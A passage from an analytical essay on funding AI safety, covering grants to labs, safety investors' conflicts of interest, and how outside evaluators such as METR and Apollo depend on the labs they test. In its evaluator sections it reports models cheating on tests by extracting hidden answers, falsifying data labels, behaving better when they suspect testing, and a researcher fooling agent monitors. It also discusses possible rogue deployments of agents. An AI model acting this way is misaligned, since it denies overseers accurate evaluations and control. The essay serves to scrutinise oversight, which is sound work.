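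One of those three shows the same funder starting small. In 2016 it recommended $500,000 for MIRI despite strong reservations about the institute's research, which it explained publicly. It held back a larger sum partly because it found the technical quality of MIRI's work hard to judge. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) describes renewing the grant and increasing it to $3.75 million over three years. The funder was more cautious with a small research institute than with a lab trying to advance the state of the art.

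Open Philanthropy's deeper review of OpenAI was due in 2020. In a July 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, Magnuson (2022) reported searching the funder's website and the forum without finding it. Magnuson also saw no later grants to OpenAI in the funder's database and guessed that the funder had not judged the lab a significant positive force, but called this speculation.

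The only person who answered on the forum gave a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had become a limited-profit company in 2019, two years into the grant, and so had much better sources of money. Either reason could have led the funder not to renew, but the next donor would draw very different lessons from each.

Open Philanthropy had never promised to publish the review. In its report on 2017, it said it was internally reviewing its strategies and impact in each cause and might publish summaries later. The nearest thing to a later public verdict on the grant seems to be a partly garbled remark Karnofsky made on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023.

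A private review may still have helped the funder, but it couldn't help anyone else considering a similar grant. A funder that wants to keep a lab's trust also has reason to be tactful in what it publishes. OpenAI's staff reviewed even the original explanation of the grant before it went online.

By 2020, the funder could do little to influence OpenAI by ending its payments. A $10 million payment equaled almost a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017, but it mattered far less once the company could take investors' money. Withholding it would hardly have slowed OpenAI, even if the funder had found that the company was doing harm. Karnofsky kept the funder's board seat until 2021, after the payments had ended, and there isn't any sign that the funder used the end of the grant as a threat.

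### Investing in AI and giving away the proceeds

Commitments also constrain the people who make them. The clearest example is Tallinn, whose policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so his giving depends on companies whose products frighten him.

He defends the policy on three grounds. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so refusing to invest wouldn't stop them. He gives more when he is richer. And the world needs his giving more if AI progresses quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well, so the shares act as a kind of insurance. He has tried to imagine a world in which he turned Anthropic down, and it doesn't seem obviously better to him.

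Some other donors draw the opposite conclusion from the last point. If Anthropic does very well, many people who care about AI safety get rich at the same time, and each extra dollar buys less. A donor who wants money when it is scarce should then hold something else.

Tallinn said that the difficulty of turning shares into cash was a big constraint on his giving. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the channels he gives through, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He said that about half of his philanthropy fell outside those grants.

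Anthropic's stock market listing has only partly solved this. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reported on November 29 that the company had made Tallinn a billionaire. But *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days, though they may be released early, after first-quarter 2027 results. If Tallinn is among them, he may have to wait until mid-May 2027, six years after he bought his first shares. At METR's current doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete will roughly triple by then.

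The policy works as a way to raise money for safety, but selling won't reverse the original investment. The buyer will pay Tallinn, and Anthropic will keep what he gave it in 2021.

### Turning the shares down

Wei Dai, by contrast, declined to invest in Anthropic's first round. By Dai's account, the round valued the company at $1 billion, and Anthropic invited a number of people from the safety community to join, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement. Dai did not want to signal that another lab was a good idea or that its leaders were likely to be careful enough, and also worried about becoming biased in Anthropic's favour, in thought as well as in speech.

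Investing would have given Dai no influence over the company. Smaller investors would put their money into a separate vehicle, whose manager would hold the votes. Anthropic said this was common among technology startups. Dai believed that, but noted that the company could have passed the votes through to the investors.

Refusing to invest was expensive, because Anthropic is now worth about $1.5 trillion. Even if later share issues had shrunk an early stake by two-thirds, $100,000 invested in that round would now be worth $50 million, all of which could have gone to safety work.

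One commenter thought Dai could have invested and said publicly that the investment was not an endorsement, since the sum would have been trivial to Anthropic. Another replied that companies tend to shut investors who criticize them out of later funding rounds. The same commenter added that much of Anthropic's early talent had joined because people in AI safety seemed to approve of the company, and that owning shares discourages the owner from criticizing it. If companies do shut out critics, such a disclaimer is harder for an investor to make than the first commenter suggested.

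Dai also seems not to have mentioned turning down the shares until 2023. Dai had formed a view of Dario Amodei's ideas about safety from a private document, and thought it bad manners to discuss that in public. Turning the shares down kept Dai's judgement independent, but engineers deciding in 2021 whether to join Anthropic could not learn anything from the refusal.

Tallinn accepts that refusing to invest, as Dai did, looks better as a policy for a whole group. When one investor refuses, someone else buys the shares, but if everyone the safety community trusted had refused, Anthropic would have had no trusted investors to point to when recruiting. Dai doubts that people's decisions are linked closely enough for this to be a strong argument, and gives more ordinary reasons for refusing.

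### What equity does to judgement

Karnofsky's case shows how large a financial stake can become. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Karnofsky in July 2025, Wiblin put the Karnofsky family's stake in Anthropic in the tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that a later company filing showed that each of the seven co-founders, including Karnofsky's wife, held about 240 million shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* gives the value of each co-founder's stake after the listing, which is at least twenty times the top of Wiblin's range.

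Karnofsky called the worry about his judgement "totally legitimate", though he said he had never cared much about money. He also thought financial interests were not completely different in kind from ideology and personal history, which distort everyone's views. That is fair, but a listener can discount a known shareholding more easily than a hidden grudge, so his point is a good argument for disclosure and a weaker one for worrying less about equity.

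A conflict of interest matters for staged bets because it spoils the signal. Suppose a supporter with shares always recognises a good lab, but recognises a bad one only 20% of the time. The staged bet is then worth

0.2 + 8 × (0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 0.8) = 1.72

An unbiased supporter with an 80% accurate signal gets 3. The bias removes nearly two-thirds of the gain from staging, and the biased supporter may not notice, because every good lab they meet confirms their judgement.

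Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would remove most of their personal gain. But Canelakes reports that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders can still change their minds, so charities can't safely plan around the money.

Fairly early employees also get a three-for-one match on pledges of up to half their equity, according to a staff member's comment under *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*. Someone with $10 million in shares could pledge $5 million and direct $20 million to charity, including the match.

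These promises spread the interest in Anthropic's share price well beyond its shareholders. Canelakes estimates that the charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, were worth about $144 billion at the closing price on November 23, $12 billion less than four days earlier. Much of this money may go to causes unrelated to AI, but a safety organisation that hopes for part of it now has some reason to want the stock to do well.

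Karnofsky sees a related problem with Coefficient Giving, the funder he used to run. He said his ties to Anthropic can create a real or perceived conflict of interest for some recipients of Coefficient Giving's money. He thought this problem was fading, and that it had become awkward for one or a few very large funders to cover everything.

### Devices for keeping a way out

Funders and investors have tried several ways to limit their commitment.

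| Device | Who tried it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a small grant | Open Philanthropy, with MIRI | It published its doubts, then gave more |
| Review questions set in advance | Open Philanthropy, with OpenAI | No stated threshold for stopping, and no published review that forum users could find |
| A small stake | Tallinn, in DeepMind | He had too few shares to affect the sale to Google |
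| Non-voting shares | FTX, in Anthropic | Anthropic got the money and FTX got no vote |
| Giving the shares away | Moskovitz and Tuna, with Anthropic | They gave up the personal profit, but their non-profit still gains if the price rises |

Small and non-voting stakes in an AI lab limit the damage less than they seem to. A small stake limits it if the amount invested is also small. A large non-voting stake speeds the lab up as much as any other investment of the same size, but gives up the influence that might have justified the investment. It suits an investor who wants a return, or a founder who wants to keep control.

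The most promising option on the list is an exit condition that an outsider could check, and neither of Open Philanthropy's grants seems to have had one. For example, a funder could say it will stop paying if a lab cuts its safety staff by a third, releases a model before finishing the tests it promised, or changes its legal form without telling the board. Publishing the condition would make it harder for the funder to justify staying after the lab had broken it. But a lab might comply only with the letter of the condition, so the funder would still need some room for judgement.

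### The price of keeping options open

A backer's influence may depend on its commitment. A lab has little reason to share its plans with a backer who could be gone in a year, and Open Philanthropy hoped its partnership would help it form relationships with top researchers, which takes time. In the staged bet with an 80% accurate signal, this objection succeeds only if being provisional cuts the good a backer can do by more than 43%. If the signal is right just 60% of the time, a cut of 11% is enough. So a funder that can't learn much should either commit fully or not fund the lab at all.

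Open Philanthropy wanted to stay close to a leading lab and react to events, which was a way of keeping its options open. But a supporter who is close to a lab gets better information and also makes friends there, and sometimes holds shares, which can make bad news harder to accept. The person best placed to review the OpenAI grant sat on OpenAI's board and had close personal ties to its staff. A funder could keep getting information from the insider and have somebody else decide whether to renew the grant.

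Delay does more harm when AI advances quickly. At METR's doubling time, the length of task that AI can do grows tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold in three, so a funder that copied the OpenAI timetable today would hold its main review under very different conditions. In the staged bet, waiting is better than committing at once unless the delay shrinks the good from the second stage by more than 57%. If the signal were 60% accurate, that threshold would be only 15%.

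One remedy is to tie reviews to events as well as dates. OpenAI's change of legal form in 2019 would have been an obvious time to reconsider the grant, a year before the deeper review was due. A lab's first outside investment or the departure of its head of safety could also trigger a review.

Some opportunities also disappear while a funder waits. A seat on OpenAI's board cost $30 million in 2017, and it is hard to imagine the company offering one at that price a few years later. In such cases waiting is irreversible too, and the wilderness model no longer fits, because it assumes that whoever waits can still build next year. How much this matters depends on the influence discount, since a funder loses little by missing a seat that would have changed little.

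Karnofsky raised a different objection in the same 2025 interview, calling option value "kind of a bad concept" in policy. Companies and non-profits often try to preserve it when they don't know what to do. But giving a government the power to go either way is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office when the time comes or whether they will share the aims of those who created the option.

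His point carries over to labs. Some people support a safety-minded lab so that the world will have a responsible developer at the frontier when it needs one. But the lab's founders, directors and later owners will decide what to do with that position. If they go ahead whatever the signal, the staged bet is worth 1, the same as committing at once. If they go ahead only when the 80% accurate signal is bad, perhaps because reckless labs attract the most investment, it is worth

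0.2 + 8 × (0.55 × 0.2 − 0.45 × 0.8) = −1.8

The objection is much weaker against a yearly grant, because the funder that learns from the first year also decides whether to fund the second. The funder can still decide badly, but nobody else can use the option for their own purposes.

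## Evaluators that work with the labs

A funder who plans to stop supporting a lab if it behaves badly needs to know how it is behaving. Outsiders see little of a lab's work, and insiders may own shares in the lab. Evaluation organisations can supply some of the missing information, and a donor can fund them without giving the lab money. But evaluators depend on the labs they check to give them access.

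### How an engagement works

Until recently, most outside testing happened in the last days or weeks before a model's release. Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (a model secretly working against its developers), had three days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model can do damage before release, while only the company's own staff are using it.

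In September 2026 the leaders of several labs promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, the non-profit Transluce, set out the terms of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

For six weeks starting in early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one unreleased model. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and examine some of the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception. OpenAI decides whether they get more than this, and it approves the people Transluce sends.

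OpenAI pays neither Transluce nor its staff, though it covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask Transluce to redact confidential information. Transluce cannot publish any results about unreleased models, the ones outsiders know least about. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit, where Paul Christiano now sits.

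The published terms don't oblige OpenAI to act on a bad result. Unlike the committee, Transluce can't halt a release. Labs have made some general promises in their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one, and described how such policies set capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, and commit the company to testing for them. An evaluator's finding can feed into that process, but the company runs it.

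A critical review may lead only to a better document. In May 2026, three months after Anthropic began selling Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research by that model or any weaker Anthropic model. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the release. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

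Other findings give a lab something to fix. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost at once, so a current model, which has to reason in writing, would find them much harder to evade.

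### Dependence without payment

METR has never taken money from AI companies, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, other than senior decision-makers, if they made up less than half its funding. It now refuses any donation that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. METR could lose a lot of potential funding as a result, because Anthropic's staff have pledged so much of their stock to charity.

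METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be expensive. It also needs their permission to see anything they haven't released. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, and METR worked with the developer on 12. The other three covered models that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can test an American lab's model without the lab's help once the model is on sale, but that is too late to affect the release.

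Labs set conditions on the evaluators they work with. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. Both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

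METR got better terms for a study of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally. None of the four could veto the public report, but each could withdraw without an announcement until it approved the release of its information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good working relationships influenced this design and made METR slower to object to redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

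METR's dependence on the labs has not stopped it from publishing unfavorable conclusions about them. It found that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. It is harder to judge how many milder criticisms METR has held back because of that dependence.

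People also move between labs and evaluators. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. METR recruits researchers who might otherwise join a lab, because it needs people who can follow a lab's technical arguments. These researchers may understand a lab's weak points better than anyone else outside it, but they may also have friends there or hope to work there next.

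Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four partners, is the hardest to distinguish from a contractor. It studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this made the arrangement look a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

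Evaluators can also get less access than they hoped for. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and by December 4 it was complaining publicly. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can independently establish it.

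Meinke could complain because Apollo had negotiated the right to describe the limits on its work. Transluce likewise will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. These rights are valuable because a lab that restricts an evaluator can't then present the result as a full inspection. They are also fairly new. When METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, never saw the final model, and had no right to tell anyone outside OpenAI what it found. METR later asked people not to call that work an audit.

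### Who pays

| Evaluator | Who pays for its evaluations | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, including the UK government's AI Security Institute | No money from AI companies or their employees |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Transluce pays its staff, OpenAI pays for computing | Publishes what OpenAI refused |
| Apollo Research | Usually the company | Fee never depends on the result |
| SecureBio | Often the company | Fee disclosed and never dependent on the result |
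| Epoch AI, for FrontierMath | OpenAI | Some problems that OpenAI has not seen |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | No need for customers or donors |

Apollo Research asks companies to pay a fair market price for evaluations because it thinks evaluation should become an established industry like others. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of its evaluation. Apollo has also shown that it can say no, since *A Science of Scheming* records that it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

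SecureBio has more complicated ties. One of its divisions tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. The model's developer typically pays for the evaluation, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The other division looks for new outbreaks by sequencing genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. At the time of the GPT-5.5 evaluation, it was waiting to hear about a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

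The AI division's leaders knew about the pending grant but still published a report with several criticisms of GPT-5.5. The most serious was that on some tests the model seemed to refuse a dangerous question, then gave the information when answering a closely related one. The detection division later received its $17.2 million.

This is good evidence that the money didn't suppress a serious finding, but it can't rule out a gradual softening in tone. The SecureBio employee who negotiated the grant worries more about that than about open pressure. The two divisions have separate leaders and budgets, which should help, but this doesn't shield the AI division from the influence of its own fees. For that, SecureBio relies on rules. It controls the wording of its public reports, and developers can have confidential information removed but can't use redactions to hide bad results.

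Epoch AI, which had no such disclosure rule, got into trouble over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that it released in November 2024 without naming a sponsor. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to disclose that OpenAI had funded the work. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known this.

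Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that Epoch's contract had stopped it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it that April. That version differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, so the gap doesn't show that anyone cheated. But OpenAI had sponsored the benchmark and had undisclosed access to the answers, so Epoch could no longer expect people to take the 25% score on trust.

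The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most independent funding because its money comes from the government, so it doesn't need to please customers or donors. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. But it still depends on developers' cooperation to test a model early, and a government can have its own reasons to stay friendly with a large AI company.

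### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether these arrangements matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial of an alternative, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

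The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

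Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Their reported readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the system rather than from who signed up. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

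The trial gives strong reason to worry about letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. It is weaker evidence about payment alone, because the researchers changed who paid the auditors, how they were chosen and how their work was checked all at once. METR's refusal of company money matches only the first of these changes. A lab still chooses whether to work with METR, and nobody routinely sends a second team to repeat METR's tests.

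AI evaluators also differ from Gujarat's auditors in ways that should make them more honest. Many evaluators took the job because they fear advanced AI, and donors who share that fear will notice if their evaluations become too lenient. The Gujarat auditors competed for plants' business and had little to gain from accuracy until the trial rewarded it.

AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution readings. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but even careful AI evaluators may measure different things. NTI (2026), a security non-profit that has convened evaluators from China, Europe and the United States, notes that differences in method can make findings about the same model look inconsistent, and that none of these biological evaluations measures risk directly. The regulator's role matters too. The plants in Gujarat had reason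 to clean up because truthful reports went to somebody who could punish them.

Donors could still use the parts of the experiment that labs have not adopted. They could pay one evaluator to repeat a sample of another's tests. They could also offer to run a central pool that labs pay into, with someone other than the lab assigning the evaluator. A lab would probably accept repeat tests more readily than an evaluator it did not choose.

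### Tests as targets

Evaluators can do harm by speeding up AI progress. A developer can use a test to find where its model is weak. It can also train directly on the test, or try several training methods and keep the one that scores best. Even if OpenAI promised not to train on FrontierMath, for instance, it could still use the scores to choose between training methods.

Suppose a benchmark helped a lab choose methods that make training 1% more efficient. That figure is invented, but at the rate of improvement Patel and Han measured, the gain would be worth about six days of progress. It would last only until the lab built a similar test of its own. OpenAI could afford to hire mathematicians, so Epoch's help was largely replaceable. A few hundred problems are also too few to teach a model much mathematics directly.

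Safety tests can become targets too. OpenAI and Apollo Research developed tests for scheming, then tried a training method meant to reduce it. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions fell from around 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this lowered the rate. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over fully outside tests. The project was still worth doing because Apollo helped to find out how far the method could be trusted, but an organisation that helps to develop a method is no longer an outside judge of it.

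Scores can also intensify a race by showing investors and rivals who is ahead. METR's time horizon is especially easy to use this way because it reduces a model's ability to one number. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that number depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR said that none of these was a robust measurement. The technology news site eWeek (2026) put that caveat in its headline, which suggests that an evaluator who is blunt about uncertainty can get the press to repeat it.

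The main reply to worries about scoreboards is that governments and the public need the test results too, and that labs would measure their models anyway and publish the flattering results. Evaluators can limit the damage from scoreboards by keeping some tests private. SecureBio, for example, forbids training on its tests, reports only summary scores so that developers can't tell which questions a model failed, and keeps a separate set of questions that no outsider sees.

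### Clean reports

A report that finds no problems can do more harm than a leaked test if it persuades people that a dangerous model is safe. Existing tests do miss problems. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that monitoring of a limited internal rollout revealed the misbehavior.

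Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens the evidence from good behaviour. GPT-6 Astra voiced this suspicion in 41–51% of Apollo's samples. In Apollo's tests, it falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that, given the model's suspicions and the three-day limit, the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

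Whether a weak test helps depends on what the lab would have done without it. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of a dangerous flaw. The lab releases it after a clean report and holds it back after a bad one, and the test never raises a false alarm. The table gives the chance that the lab releases a dangerous model.

| | No test | Test catches 20% of flaws | Test catches 80% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
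| Lab would have released anyway | 20% | 16% | 4% |
| Lab would have waited | 0% | 16% | 4% |

Even the weak test helps a little at a lab that would have gone ahead regardless, but it does a lot of harm at a lab that would have waited, because it gives that lab a reason to go ahead. As with Dai's legible problems, the danger is greatest at a fairly careful lab. The table leaves out the benefits of releasing a safe model, which could justify the strong test's 4%.

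After a clean report from the weak test, the chance of a flaw is 0.16 ÷ 0.96, or about 17%. Readers who think the test is the strong one will put that chance at 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or about 5%. So the evaluator does much less harm if it gets readers to understand how weak its test is. This is why it matters that METR calls some of its own numbers unreliable and that Apollo sometimes declines to draw a conclusion.

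Labs have an interest in the stronger reading. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists building trust as one reason to invite outside testers. That is a reasonable aim, and the trust may be deserved. But a politician who hears that independent experts have examined a model may not ask whether they had three days or four months. METR's involvement could then take pressure off a company that would otherwise face tougher rules.

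The SecureBio grant raises a similar problem. OpenAI could point to the Foundation's $17.2 million as proof that it takes biological risks seriously, and so avoid costlier safeguards. The employee who negotiated the grant called this the biggest concern about it, but expected the effect on OpenAI's safeguards to be small, because fear of lawsuits and bad publicity does much more to make a company careful than an outbreak detector does to make it less careful. The employee considered the grant strongly positive overall.

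Evaluators' defenders can also point out that companies don't need outside tests to reassure people. Without METR and Apollo, the public would have only the companies' own reports, which the Anthropic survey shows can contain errors. An outsider who says "the evidence does not support this claim" makes it harder for a company to reassure the public. This defence is strong for evaluators who publish criticism but weak for those who help a lab in private and let it use their name.

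METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator that holds this view can't treat a clean result as good news without also looking at how the lab trained the model, which requires much deeper access.

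### Applying the three rules

The influence discount for an evaluator depends mainly on whether it has access and whether anyone acts on its findings, and a board member's influence depends on both too. More money does not get an evaluator more access, but it does pay for staff. METR has described staffing as the main limit on its work, because it has to compete with the salaries that labs pay. An evaluator can also publish its findings, which a director usually cannot do, so they can reach legislators, insurers, journalists and rival labs even if the lab ignores them. A donor should therefore apply a smaller discount to an evaluator with strong publication rights than to a private adviser, and should ask to see the contract before giving.

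Donations are much harder to replace at some evaluators than at others. METR declines donations from AI labs and their employees, so a gift from anyone else is hard to replace. Apollo charges customers, and when it became a for-profit company in January 2026, investors offered it more money than it wanted. A donation to Apollo probably adds less, except when it funds work that no customer will buy, such as research on how to detect scheming.

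Support for evaluators is fairly easy to reverse. A donor can give for a year and stop. An evaluator can also refuse its next engagement, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6, and the public can learn something from the refusal. An evaluator's funder has much clearer signals to act on than a lab's funder does, such as whether the lab granted the access it promised, allowed publication, and fixed what the evaluator found. A funder could promise in advance to stop paying for any engagement in which the evaluator can't publicly describe the limits on its work. Some effects would remain after the funder left, including whatever the labs had learned from the tests and the trust that earlier clean reports had created.

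Most evaluators seem to accelerate AI development only slightly, and they also slow it somewhat, since a researcher who joins METR instead of a lab is one fewer person building AI. Moves in the opposite direction, like those of Mechanize's founders, add to acceleration. The clearest risk is a capability benchmark that a lab commissions and keeps private, because it gives the lab a better measuring tool and leaves the public with a number it can't check. Funders could refuse to support that work and still pay for tests of safeguards, monitoring and sabotage, where a better score is less likely to mean a more powerful model.

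Together, the rules favour funding evaluators over labs. A donor does best with an evaluator that doesn't depend on labs for money, can publish bad news, and tells readers when its tests can't support a conclusion. The case for funding an evaluator is much weaker if its reports mostly help careful labs stop hesitating.

### Government evaluators

Three bills before the US Congress in late 2026, none of which is law, would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

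Government evaluators would have much more of what made the Gujarat reform work. They would have a right to access the lab, without having to stay on good terms with it, and taxpayers would fund them. They would send bad reports to someone with the power to act. The lab could no longer withdraw quietly or treat a request for training records as a favour. This would remove much of the dependence that METR describes.

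Having government officials do the evaluations wouldn't make the tests any better. A model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test will do so whoever runs the test. The government also pays far less than the labs, so officials might lack the skills to challenge a lab's arguments, or might leave to work for one. They may have to keep more secret than METR does, particularly about weapons. Karnofsky's doubt about option value also applies fully here. A future administration that wanted fast AI progress could keep the evaluators and ignore their findings, and the labs could still tell the public that the government had people inside.

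Independent evaluators would therefore still have work to do, including repeating the first team's measurements as a second team. They could also train officials and develop the methods they use, as METR already does under a contract with the European AI Office. Donors could leave routine testing to the state and pay for this work instead.

The case for private funding is stronger in the short run because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, METR's current figure, it would double five times, or grow about 32-fold, before the government's evaluators were in place. Until then, the only people testing the most advanced American models from inside the companies may be those the companies have chosen to admit.

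## Companies that sell safety

An evaluator funded by donations can grow only as fast as its donors allow. Safety-branded startups try to avoid this limit by charging for their work. In 2026 Tallinn told Hsu that the world was spending roughly $1 trillion a year on building up AI and at most $1 billion on making it safe. If AI developers spent even 1% of that trillion on safety tools, the companies selling those tools would take in $10 billion a year, ten times Tallinn's upper estimate of all current spending on safety.

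Selling a tool also gets it used. A researcher who publishes a way to detect deception can only hope that a lab will adopt it. A company that sells such a tool employs engineers to make it work on the customer's model, and learns quickly if it doesn't.

The customers with the biggest budgets and the most dangerous models are the frontier labs, and a company with only three or four customers risks losing much of its revenue if it offends one. Labs will also pay more for a tool that improves their products, as tools that make a model more reliable usually do. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell. Investors add to the pressure, because they need sales to grow fast enough to justify the price they paid for their shares. Suppose a startup earns $2 million a year from a monitor that catches misbehaving AI agents and $20 million from software that helps labs train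 better models. Most of its staff could end up working on the training software even if nobody at the company argues against safety.

### Goodfire

Goodfire started in San Francisco in 2024 to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* puts the company's funding at more than $209 million. Most of this came in February 2026, when Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million round that valued the company at $1.25 billion.

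Goodfire sells a software platform that customers use to find out what a model has learned, change how it behaves and monitor it in use. Some of its partners work in medicine and biology, including the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre. Goodfire and a company called Prima Mente examined a model trained on biological data and identified a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Such customers make Goodfire less dependent on the frontier labs, though their projects do little to prevent an AI catastrophe.

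In February Goodfire said it was beginning to put more energy into training models. It had already used signals from inside a language model to train that model to make things up half as often. Some people in the safety community worry that training on these signals spoils interpretability as an independent check, because a model trained to satisfy a detector may learn to lie in ways the detector misses.

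Suppose a model gives deceptive answers 10% of the time and a detector catches 90% of them, so 1% of all answers are undetected lies. Training against the detector cuts deceptive answers to 2%, but the detector now catches only 20% of them. Detected lies fall from 9% of answers to 0.4%, which looks like a large improvement, but undetected lies rise from 1% to 1.6%.

Goodfire argues that developers who understand a model can correct a specific fault instead of training blindly. In September Ai2, a non-profit that builds open AI models, described how Goodfire had used its training software to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples in the training data. Goodfire then tested fixes that kept the model's gains in ability. Correcting the data puts less direct pressure on a model to evade a detector. A lab that cared only about having a better product would also want to buy this service.

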